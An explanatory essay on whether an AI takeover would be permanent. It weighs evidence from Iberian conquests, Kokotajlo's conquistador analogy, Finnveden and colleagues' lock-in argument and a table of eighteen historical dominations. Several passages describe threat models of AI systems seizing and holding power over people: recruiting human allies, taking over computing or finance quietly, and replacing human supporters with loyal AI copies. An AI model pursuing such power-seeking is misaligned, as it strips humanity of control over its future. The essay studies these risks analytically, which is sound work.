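# Would AI Rule Be Permanent? The Evidence from Conquests and Empires That Were Reversed

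## What is the argument from past conquests to AI rule?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human society. Most writing about takeover is about how likely it is and how to prevent it, and much less is about whether people could later regain power. The history of conquest is one of the few sources of evidence on that question. Groups with a modest lead in weapons or organisation have often come to rule populations far larger than their own, as Spain did in Mexico and Peru and Britain did in India, but most of that rule has since ended. If human conquerors could not keep their power, AI systems of roughly human ability might not keep theirs either.

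Whether AI rule would be permanent matters because a very long future is at stake. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. A century is one ten-thousandth of a million years. People who live through a century of bad rule may lose everything, but if it then ends, later generations still have nearly all of the future, which they would lose if the rule never ended.

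Permanence would also make a takeover an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) built an argument for such a catastrophe from separate premises and gave each a probability. One premise, as listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that power-seeking by AI systems will grow to the point of permanently disempowering all of humanity. Someone could accept that AI systems would take power but doubt that they would keep it permanently.

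*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that the loss is permanent. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance that, if it does, people still avoid extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent loss of influence. The risk of a permanent loss by this route is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). The paper gives no values, but if *p* were 10%, the risk would be 1% with *Q* at 0.9 and 8% with *Q* at 0.2. A separate term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, such as through a slow handover of decisions. People who cite the fall of empires as reassurance are in effect claiming that *Q* is high.

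### Losing power and regaining it

AI rulers are AI systems that hold the decisive power over a society, whether they seized it or people handed it to them. People are disempowered when they lose the ability to decide what happens to their society. Bales distinguishes three senses of the word "disempowerment" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Under *domination*, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over what people do. *Incapacitation* takes away people's capacity to get food and shelter, form friendships, find meaning and otherwise build a good life. *Disenfranchisement* takes away humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The definition used here is closest to disenfranchisement, which is also what colonial rule most reliably imposed. For example, a farmer under a foreign governor might keep land, family and religion but have no say in the law.

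Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises the same work as saying that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Both points slightly favour the optimist, but they don't settle how long a milder disempowerment would last.

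A reversal happens when a dominated people regain power themselves, so replacing one set of rulers with another does not count. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought and trained, killed the reigning sultan and took over the state. They ruled for 267 years, until the Ottoman Turks defeated them. Ordinary Egyptians did not gain power either time.

Rule is permanent if it lasts so long, and the rulers defend it so well, that the ruled have no realistic means of ending it. This is hard to establish by observation. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone claiming permanence must explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. A historian can show that a domination was not permanent by pointing to its end, but cannot show that one is permanent just by pointing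 out that a people has been powerless for four hundred years.

A related idea is lock-in, a state in which some feature of a civilisation, such as who rules it, is very unlikely to change for as long as the civilisation lasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that "impossible" depends on whose options one has in mind, which is a problem when the most powerful actors are machines built to dislike certain changes. They instead define lock-in by uncertainty, so that a feature locks in when a wide range of long-run outcomes becomes much narrower.

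The difference between these definitions matters for an AI ruler that could hand power back but never will. Ord's wording leaves it unclear whether anything is locked in, since somebody could change it, whereas the other definition counts the outcome as locked in as soon as it becomes predictable. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats rulers who could change course but won't as a central case of lock-in. Like Ord's wording, the definition of permanence above is about the ability to change the outcome, but it counts only the ability of the ruled.

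The last term, near-peer, describes a side that is modestly stronger than its opponent in technology, organisation or experience, but that the opponent can still hurt. The history of empires is relevant to AI systems of about human ability because nobody can assume that their victory would be final. It would be irrelevant if AI rulers stood as far above people as people stand above cattle.

Such systems might still win. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, points out that the conquistadors took empires without any "god-like" advantage. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that humanity can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability). Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system need not beat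 people at everything to matter a great deal, but they add that this does not show the outcome would be permanent.

### The optimistic argument

The Oman Observer column *The coming fall of the AI empire* gives the popular version of the argument, that an AI empire would fall because "no empire, however powerful, has ever lasted forever". The column attributes the fall of empires to arrogance, overreach and subjects who learn to use their rulers' laws and weapons, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to be arrogant. Its examples include Rome, whose western provinces mostly passed to new kings instead of regaining independence. A more careful version of the argument has three premises.

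1. Near-peer rule over larger populations has usually ended in a reversal. Testing this means asking how long such rule lasted, what ended it, and which conquered peoples never regained power. It also means asking how small Iberian forces defeated much larger states, because the cases are relevant only if the conquerors really were near-peers, and how much weight the whole record can bear.
2. The causes of those endings are general, so that they threaten any near-peer ruler and not only human empires of a certain period. This has to be tested cause by cause: armed revolt, the unwillingness of imperial powers to go on paying, the help of rival powers, the idea of self-determination, and mass noncooperation (the organised withdrawal of work, taxes, obedience or trade, without arms).
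3. AI rulers of about human ability would be near-peers, open to the same causes. The main test is whether they would depend on people, as past rulers did.

It follows that AI rule would probably end in a reversal too.

The popular version usually leaves out premise 3, which is the easiest premise to accept without noticing. "About human ability" describes what one system can do, but leaves open how many systems there are, how fast they run and whether they conflict with each other. Officials who are no cleverer than their subjects are a near-peer ruling class if there are a few thousand of them, but might not be if there are ten billion.

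### The counter-argument

The reply is that past rule was unstable for particular reasons, and AI could remove them. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the detailed case. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and it deliberately focuses on roughly human-level systems, the same kind of AI the optimist has in mind. The paper lists four things that have destabilised sovereign states and explains how each might disappear.

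Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention first. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spaniards and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would face no outsiders. No such government has ever existed, but they reply that one has not been technically feasible for long, so we can learn little from its absence. That is fair, but the argument requires a single world government, because AI rulers who held only some countries, or who had split the world between them, would still have rivals.

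Regimes also change because people age and die, and a successor or a new generation of voters wants something else. Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them against accident and assassination. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is less clear how much ageing and death mattered in the past. Finnveden and colleagues themselves mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power only four years longer. Colonial empires also routinely outlived their kings and governors, so it seems that removing death would have changed little for them.

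Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This effect would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented all the major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues think it could end much earlier, because new values help a faction win only if the factions start out roughly equal. A coalition that is already dominant, with any number of loyal AI agents, would have no rivals of similar strength. They also suggest that AI regimes would not need justifying beliefs as human regimes do. A monarchy may need a religion to quiet its subjects' egalitarian instincts, whereas an AI official could simply share the regime's goal.

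The paper does allow for one awkward case. Suppose an institution wants to keep power, obey the wishes of some human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads those people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these three aims. An AI ruler with some residual respect for human wishes would be in this position. This is probably the paper's most hopeful passage for anyone who expects changed norms to matter.

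The remaining source is internal rebellion, which they divide into two cases. In the first, essential supporters such as the army or the security forces launch a coup or let one happen. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals replaced those supporters, nobody would be left to defect. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal, which becomes implausible once the gap in power is large enough. They think a dominant institution could assign an AI system to watch every person, though they doubt it would need to. In 2022, eight high-end chips could be rented for about $10 an hour, and their combined computing power was probably similar to a human brain's or greater. They expect AI systems to far outnumber people. Past conquerors, by contrast, were a small minority among the people they ruled.

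Together, these points are a strong reply to anyone who thinks the historical record settles the matter, but they are weaker as a prediction. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that very stable institutions would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build them. In addition, their list of sources of instability is about sovereign states, and colonies differ from these in two ways. First, an invasion that brings down a government often just gives its subjects a new one, as it did for the Aztecs' subjects, so some of the instability on the list never helped the people being ruled. Second, a colonial empire can end while the state behind it survives, as the British state did after giving up India. The list leaves out rulers who decide to go home, and it is an open question whether AI rulers would have anywhere to go.

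Another gap is that the argument assumes an institution whose AI systems reliably share its goals, so somebody must already have solved the alignment problem of giving AI systems the goals one intends. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI. Applying their argument to that case requires the further assumption that the AI rulers could align their own copies and successors. This may be possible, and the paper describes ways to limit drift, such as reloading an unaltered early version to judge hard cases or letting many slightly different copies vote. But Finnveden and colleagues also warn that copies of a human mind might come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness, and they are less sure about stable goals than about the rest of their case.

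### A test for each cause

The optimist and the pessimist disagree mostly about why conquests were reversed, so counting fallen empires will not settle their disagreement. For each cause of reversal, we need to know what it acted on, what conditions it required, and whether AI rulers would leave those conditions in place.

Caplan's explanation of the Soviet loss of faith requires two conditions. There had to be a visibly better society abroad, and the loyalty of party officials had to depend on their beliefs. Neither condition would hold under a single AI government of the whole world. If there were several AI governments with free human societies next door, the first condition would hold, but the comparison would have to weaken the loyalty of AI officials, and whether it could depends on how firmly their goals are fixed. If those governments still relied on human soldiers and clerks, both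 conditions would hold, and a similar loss of faith could occur.

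## How did small Iberian forces defeat much larger states?

In less than thirty years in the early sixteenth century, small forces from Spain and Portugal overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas and seized much of the Indian Ocean's sea trade. These three conquests are the usual evidence that a near-peer can take over a much larger society. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, March 2020) uses them to argue that AI systems would not need overwhelming superiority to take power. Whether they support that conclusion depends on why the Iberians won, which is still disputed.

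### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire, an alliance of cities under the Mexica people of Tenochtitlan, ruled several million people. Cortés had defied orders from Cuba's governor, Diego Velázquez, and turning back would probably have meant execution, according to HistoryNet. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast and resented Aztec rule, joined him. The independent state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him before joining him too.

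In November Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 200,000 people. The emperor, Moctezuma, received the Spaniards, who took him hostage and tried to rule through him. The next spring Velázquez sent a force twice the size of Cortés's own to arrest him. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and took the survivors into his army. By the time he got back the city was in revolt. Either the Spaniards or his own subjects killed Moctezuma, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses.

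Cortés and his men recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox, which had arrived with the force sent to arrest him, spread across Mexico. In May 1521 he laid siege to Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Estimates of the number of defenders range from 80,000 to 300,000. The city fell on 13 August. Spain later imposed its rule on its Indigenous allies as well, breaking the treaties it had signed with them.

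### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which was much bigger than the Aztec one, with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir around 1526, and Atahualpa, one of two surviving sons, had just won a war against the other for the throne. He agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca, mainly out of curiosity, according to a Macmillan history textbook. The Spaniards ambushed his retinue, captured him, extorted an enormous gold ransom and then executed him.

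Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves while putting down further revolts. They did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

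### The Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1515

Portugal, a country of about a million and a half people, first reached India by sea in 1498. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king draw up a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, so that nobody else could trade there without Portuguese consent. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he received more reinforcements from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. He failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

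The states Albuquerque fought had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. His ships, and probably his armour and guns, were better, but not dramatically. Local allies were again crucial. According to the Imperial & Global Forum's review (2016), Roger Crowley's history *Conquerors* emphasises that he won without the help of disease.

In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards took over empires with millions of subjects who already paid tribute to a capital. In Asia, the Portuguese took a chain of ports and the sea lanes between them, and most of the large inland states continued to govern themselves.

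### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's post presents the conquests as counterexamples to a simple model of takeover. On that model, an AI system that starts out in a laboratory with few resources would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take something like god-like intelligence or technology. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, a limited lead in technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the places they invaded. They also fought among themselves: Cortés had to defeat an army from his own side, Pizarro's men fought a civil war, and Albuquerque's rivals at home eventually got him demoted.

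In the later talk, Kokotajlo replaced the simple model with one that treats conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey, by defeating rivals in battle and by offering a better Schelling point than those rivals do. (A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to.) The conqueror doesn't need to beat everyone at once, because a victory brings in allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too.

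A force of 500 that doubled after every success would pass 200,000 after nine successes. In the discussion of the talk, one commenter suggested that such a process resembles an epidemic. Once the advantage crosses some threshold, the commenter argued, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage is. Kokotajlo agreed. If they are right, we can infer little about how superior the Spanish were from the scale of their victories.

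If an AI takeover followed this model, it would be a struggle between two groups of people instead of a war between people and robots. The group with AI advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would be the real rulers, using people who obey them to suppress those who don't. The technology could be quite ordinary. Kokotajlo mentions better software for piloting drones, analysing intelligence and producing propaganda, and rifles that fire only when the shot will hit.

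The argument is about how power can be won, and it depends on two claims that need to be checked separately. The first is that the Iberians' lead was modest, and the second is that this lead was why they won.

### How large was the lead?

The conquistadors' equipment did not make them invincible. Their arquebuses, an early type of gun, took about two minutes to reload, and the Spaniards fought mostly with swords. Tlaxcalan soldiers wore quilted cotton two or three inches thick. According to HistoryNet, it absorbed blows so well that many Spaniards wore it instead of their own armour, although it did not stop Spanish projectiles at close range. In Peru, the Incas learned quickly. The archaeologist R. Alan Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder (*Inca Apocalypse*, reviewed in Dyck (2024), *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest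 Historiography*).

Some military historians nevertheless think the gap in military power in the Americas was enormous. They attribute it to horses, pikes, metal axes and infantry that could hold a tight formation, all very old technologies, rather than to guns. On this view, a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, and the first Old World society to get an army across was likely to conquer the societies it found there.

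If they are right, the Spaniards were not near-peers in weaponry. But they meet the other half of the definition, since their opponents could hurt them badly and came close to destroying them more than once. A ruler can be far ahead in one respect and still be vulnerable because its forces are small and far from help. The American cases are therefore imperfect evidence about what a modest technological lead can do, but better evidence about what a small, vulnerable force can do.

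The evidence that the lead was small is much stronger for Asia. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution is best explained by Europeans' ability to win local support and, above all, by their deference to powerful non-Western states. He disputes the common explanation that constant war in Europe produced a "military revolution" of gunpowder armies, new tactics and strong states, which Europeans then used to conquer other continents. He argues that the defining features of this revolution were missing from European expeditions overseas. Massed musketeers firing in volleys, for example, came to dominate battles in western Europe but almost never appeared elsewhere, where Europeans fought in tiny expeditionary forces.

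According to the London Review Bookshop's summary, Sharman's later book, *Empires of the Weak*, adds two causes, disease in the Americas and European supremacy at sea, which Asian land powers did little to contest because they had little interest in naval war. Critics who think he goes too far accept that Europe had no general military lead in this period but insist that its ships, and later its public finances, mattered a great deal.

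Sharman's work supports Kokotajlo's claim that Europeans had no overwhelming superiority. But it weakens the other half of Kokotajlo's case by making Albuquerque's success look less like a conquest, because the strongest states in the region may have lost little that they cared about. A new power can get a long way without being very strong if it takes only what others don't much want to defend. It would still be worrying if AI systems quietly took over computing, logistics or finance in this way, but that is a different process from defeating an empire.

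### Skill, or the conquerors' own stories?

Kokotajlo doubts that technology was enough. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, but they probably would not have taken over Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the Iberians also needed strategic and diplomatic skill, which they gained from experience. Their opponents had never dealt with anyone like them, but Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century building forts and taking ports along the African coast.

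When American warships came in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the technological gap was wide, but Japan's government had followed events abroad for years and Dutch traders had warned it in advance. Japan kept its independence. Knowing about the outside world may have helped, but it may also have mattered little, because Japan was more united than Mexico or Peru had been and the Americans wanted trade instead of land.

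Historians are wary of explanations that rest on the conquerors' skill, because much of the evidence comes from the conquerors. According to a Kirkus Reviews article on the historian Matthew Restall, the story of Moctezuma's timid surrender comes mostly from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain. Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky, in the words of HistoryNet's review of his *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. Stefan Rinke, in another of the books in Dyck's essay, credits Cortés with charisma and a talent for organising but treats him as a typical minor noble seeking a fortune overseas.

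Kokotajlo later read three long histories and concluded that the original post held up. One was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, apparently William Prescott's work from the 1840s. Recent historians are trying to move away from Prescott's kind of story, about a few brave and resourceful Europeans, so the book is weak support for the theory that the conquerors won through superior cunning.

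The theory could still be true. Kokotajlo is right that three similar successes by people from the same small region are hard to attribute to luck. But practice at forming alliances, the habit of taking rulers hostage and the expectation of more ships from Europe would explain much of the pattern, even if Cortés was not a genius.

### Local allies

Dyck thinks the traditional question of how a few Spaniards beat huge armies is misleading. Figures for the siege of Tenochtitlan indicate that Indigenous warriors made up about 99% of Cortés's army. David Carballo, an archaeologist who wrote about the conquest for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood" because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators.

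Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) did most to popularise this correction. It rejects the ideas that a handful of exceptional men won the conquest, that they were soldiers of the king, that European superiority explains the outcome and that the conquest was soon complete. Restall shows that the conquistadors were independent adventurers, and that many of those who fought alongside them were Black Africans or Indigenous people. Publishers Weekly's review describes the conquest, in his account, as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall has since criticised his own phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards.

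The Totonacs and Tlaxcalans sided with the Spaniards because they wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and Rinke thinks some peoples lived better for a while after Tenochtitlan fell. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, began invading Guatemala in 1524 with Tlaxcalans and other Mexican peoples who far outnumbered the Spaniards. The Kaqchikel, a Maya people, joined him against their K'iche' rivals, then rebelled against him once they had experienced Spanish rule.

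All this fits Kokotajlo's model of conquest as a process of gaining allies. It is less surprising that an army of perhaps 100,000 could take Tenochtitlan than that the Spaniards, about 1% of that army, ended up ruling the other 99%. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spanish factions against each other to take power. The post's answer is partly cunning but "mostly other things", such as the Spaniards being united in the ways that mattered.

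A better explanation may be that the two sides understood the war differently. Many local leaders were fighting a familiar kind of war, in which one dominant city would replace another and a useful ally would earn a good position. They had little reason to treat all Spaniards as one side and all Indigenous peoples as the other. By the time that division mattered most, Spain was backing its men in Mexico with ships, settlers and a government. People who helped an AI system against a human rival could make the same mistake, especially if each group thought the system was its own.

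### Did disease do the work?

Readers of the post objected that it had understated the main cause, which was disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases, which by some estimates eventually killed 90% or more of them. In Peru an epidemic had led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico smallpox struck between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan and his return. In most of Africa, people did have immunity to these diseases and malaria killed the invaders, and Europeans did not take control until the late nineteenth century. On this view, the conquests show the danger of pandemics, which AI might one day help to create, but are weak evidence of what a modest lead can achieve.

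Restall also gives disease a large role. According to SuperSummary's study guide, his list of causes begins with epidemics, followed by disunity among Indigenous peoples. In a talk reported by ICT, a Native American news outlet, he said that disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel doomed the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that in Mexico, Cortés had reached the capital, captured the emperor and found allies before anyone caught smallpox. The epidemic then hit his allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge and determined army. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos, which ordinary wars and rebellions also cause.

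The debate then turned to how much power an empire loses when most of its people die. An empire 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong if losing 90% of its people reduced its power by 90%, and its defeat would be almost as remarkable. The critics answered that deaths on that scale also remove commanders and officials, leave fields untended and stop people from acting together. If the empire lost 99.9% of its power, it would be only ten times as strong as the invaders, whose other advantages would have to make up for a much smaller gap. Kokotajlo later added that the death toll at the time of the conquests was probably closer to 50% than 90%.

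The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet no small band of foreigners took over a European kingdom afterward. This rough comparison suggests that mass death is not enough without an invader able to exploit it, but it does not show whether Cortés and Pizarro could have won without mass death.

The three commanders' own campaigns can't settle whether a small force could conquer a large land empire without the help of an epidemic either, because none of them did so. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, but the Mexica drove him out, and he took the city only after the epidemic. Albuquerque won without the help of disease, but he captured ports, not an empire.

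A later case, the Battle of Plassey in 1757, comes closer. Robert Clive of the British East India Company, with about 3,000 men, defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive had arranged for Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the enemy army, to stay out of the fight. Within eight years the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. No epidemic had weakened Bengal, but the Mughal empire, to which it nominally belonged, was falling apart, and Britain had more money and better ships than sixteenth-century Portugal.

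The evidence suggests that a small force can take over a large state without the help of disease, but that disease made conquest much easier in Mexico and Peru. The people under attack were divided in all of these land conquests, so division seems closer to a requirement.

### Conquests that failed

Looking only at famous conquerors makes conquest seem likelier to succeed than it was. Kokotajlo denies picking cases to fit the argument, noting that Cortés and Pizarro attacked the two biggest empires in the Americas and that the Portuguese campaign in the Indian Ocean was not chosen from several similar attempts. Asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. But some failures were military defeats, as when Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522, just after Albuquerque's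 run of victories.

The Spaniards took over the Inca empire by seizing its ruler, but in Chile they found nobody whose capture would give them control of the whole country. The Mapuche of southern Chile lived in small self-contained communities, each with a peacetime chief who had limited authority and a separate war chief who had more. Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, contrast them with the peoples of the central Andes, most of whom the Inca state had already organised to meet its demands. The Spaniards enslaved prisoners and militarised the frontier, but by 1640 the Mapuche clearly controlled their territory, and Spanish governors had to negotiate with them at formal parleys.

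The two cases also differed in ways other than centralisation. Southern Chile offered the Spaniards very little wealth, so they had less reason to persist, and the historian Eugene Berger argues that the parleys later allowed the Spaniards to regain ground. Still, the comparison suggests that a society with one chain of command is easier to take over than one without. A country that ran its army, taxes and power grid through a few AI systems would resemble the Inca empire in this respect.

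Other expeditions failed because of rivals or bad planning. In 1534 Alvarado sailed from Central America to seize the northern part of the Inca empire for himself. Many of his Indigenous porters and servants froze to death in the Andes, and he arrived to find that Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had got there first. Pizarro and Almagro promised him a large payment to leave, but almost all of his 700 men had gone over to them, and they paid only a small part of what they had promised. The Welsers, a German banking family, received the right to govern Venezuela in 1528. They wanted mines and plantations but dealt largely in slaves, and they had lost the colony by 1556.

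Kokotajlo claims only that small forces can occasionally conquer large regions, so these failures don't refute him. But they do show that a modest lead was enough only under the right conditions. The great successes came where the outsiders could capture a rich central state, or ports that the nearest powers would not fight hard to keep, and where some local people wanted them to win.

### From seizing power to keeping it

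The conquests are good evidence that a small, vulnerable group can seize power over a much larger society if it can recruit part of that society. We can learn little from them about whether such a group can stay in power, because the advantages that won these wars were mostly temporary. Rulers would be less trusting after the invaders had kidnapped one emperor. The Incas were learning to use horses and gunpowder within a few years. Cortés got his army from people who hated Tenochtitlan, and they lost that reason to support him when the city fell.

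Ruling also required different abilities, such as collecting tribute, settling disputes, and keeping the loyalty of former allies who now had grievances of their own. Kokotajlo wonders whether disease mattered more at this stage than during the fighting, by leaving the allies too weak to resist when Spain broke its promises. If so, Spain's lasting control would have a different cause from its victory.

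The conquerors mostly failed to keep what they had won. Pizarro and Almagro both died violently within a decade of Cajamarca. The Spanish crown then tried to curb the privileges of the remaining conquerors in Peru. They rebelled, and by 1548 the crown had crushed them with the help of later settlers and, as Vergara and Quiroz stress, an alliance with local chiefs. Power in Peru thus passed to a distant government that had done little of the fighting, while the Incas remained under Spanish rule.

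The size of the original lead in weapons also does not predict how long the rule lasted. Spain's lead in Mexico was far greater than Portugal's in India, but Spain held Mexico for three centuries and Portugal held Goa for four and a half.

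## How long did such rule last, and what ended it?

Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, which was not unusually long for a conquest of this kind. Small groups that seized power over large societies often kept it for centuries, and many lost it to another conqueror rather than to the people they ruled. This matters for the first premise of the optimistic argument, that near-peer rule has usually ended in a reversal.

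### Eighteen conquests

The table below lists eighteen cases in which a force of outsiders took power over a settled society between 1200 and 1900. In each case, the force had fewer than one soldier for every ten people it came to rule, the newcomers remained a minority, and the people they ruled were able to inflict serious defeats on them. The cases were chosen without regard to how the domination ended, or whether it ended at all. These criteria exclude settler colonies such as Australia. Including them would make conquest look more permanent. The table is only a sample of the conquests that meet the criteria, and it favours famous ones.

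| Domination | Start | End | Years | Main cause of the end | Who held power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi Sultanate, northern India | 1206 | 1526 | 320 | Mughal invasion | Another conqueror |
| Mamluk Egypt | 1250 | 1517 | 267 | Ottoman invasion | Another conqueror |
| Mongol Yuan dynasty, China | 1271 | 1368 | 97 | Revolts, with the Mongols divided | Conquered people |
| Portuguese Goa | 1510 | 1961 | 451 | Indian invasion | Another state (India) |
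| Portuguese Malacca | 1511 | 1641 | 130 | Dutch siege | Another conqueror |
| Portuguese Hormuz | 1515 | 1622 | 107 | Persian and English attack | Another state (Persia) |
| New Spain (Mexico) | 1521 | 1821 | 300 | Revolt after France invaded Spain | Settlers' descendants |
| Spanish Peru | 1533 | 1824 | 291 | Armies from neighbouring ex-colonies | Settlers' descendants |
| Spanish Philippines | 1565 | 1898 | 333 | Revolt, then Spain's defeat by the United States | Another conqueror |
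| Portuguese Angola | 1576 | 1975 | 399 | Long revolt, then a coup in Lisbon | Conquered people |
| Japanese rule of the Ryukyu Islands | 1609 | none | 417 so far | None | Still Japan |
| Dutch East Indies | 1619 | 1949 | 330 | Revolt after Japanese occupation | Conquered people |
| Portuguese Ceylon | 1619 | 1656 | 37 | Attack by the Dutch and a local kingdom | Another conqueror |
| Manchu Qing dynasty, China | 1644 | 1912 | 268 | Revolution and army defections | Conquered people |
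| British India | 1757 | 1947 | 190 | Mass movement, with Britain exhausted by war | Conquered people |
| French Algeria | 1830 | 1962 | 132 | Revolt and France's loss of will | Conquered people |
| Belgian Congo | 1885 | 1960 | 75 | Belgian withdrawal after riots | Conquered people |
| French Vietnam | 1887 | 1954 | 67 | Revolt with Chinese aid | Conquered people |

The median length of rule is 268 years. Eight of the eighteen cases, or 44%, ended in a reversal. In seven, rule passed to another state, and in two it passed to the descendants of settlers.

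In one case, the Ryukyu Islands, such rule has not ended. In 1609 about 3,000 men from Satsuma, a domain in southern Japan, conquered the Ryukyu kingdom. Japan annexed the islands in 1879 and has governed them ever since, except for a period of American administration after 1945. Okinawans now vote in Japanese elections but have not regained their own state.

Only one of the nine dominations that ended before 1900, the Yuan, ended in a reversal, compared with all but one of the eight that ended later, the exception being Goa. Someone drawing up this table in 1900 would have concluded that conquered peoples hardly ever regain power, although their conquerors often lose it.

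Outside armies brought down all seven of the dominations that passed to another state. The conquered sometimes helped defeat their rulers but did not regain power. In Ceylon, the inland kingdom of Kandy joined the Dutch against the Portuguese, but the Dutch then kept most of the coast. Filipinos rebelled against Spain in 1896, but the United States took the islands two years later and fought the rebels to keep them.

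The table also counts against the idea that conquests soon cost more than they bring in. The shortest domination in it lasted 37 years, though conquests that collapse at once seldom become famous enough for a list like this. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk on the conquistadors, one commenter assumed that within about a generation, holding a conquered region costs at least roughly as much as it brings in. Kokotajlo replied that the benefits had almost always exceeded the costs, or there would have been no empires. Another commenter pointed out that the Spaniards kept their costs down by working through local elites and taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

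### How much the coding matters

Both summary figures depend on judgements that a reasonable person could make differently.

| Change to the coding | Median length in years | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 268 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Later start dates for five cases | 130 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Goa and Hormuz count as reversals | 268 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Mexico and Peru count as well | 268 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
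| The Congo and Vietnam left out | 280 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Ordinary people must gain a lasting say | 268 | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Fourteen more French colonies added | 88 | 22 of 32 (69%) |

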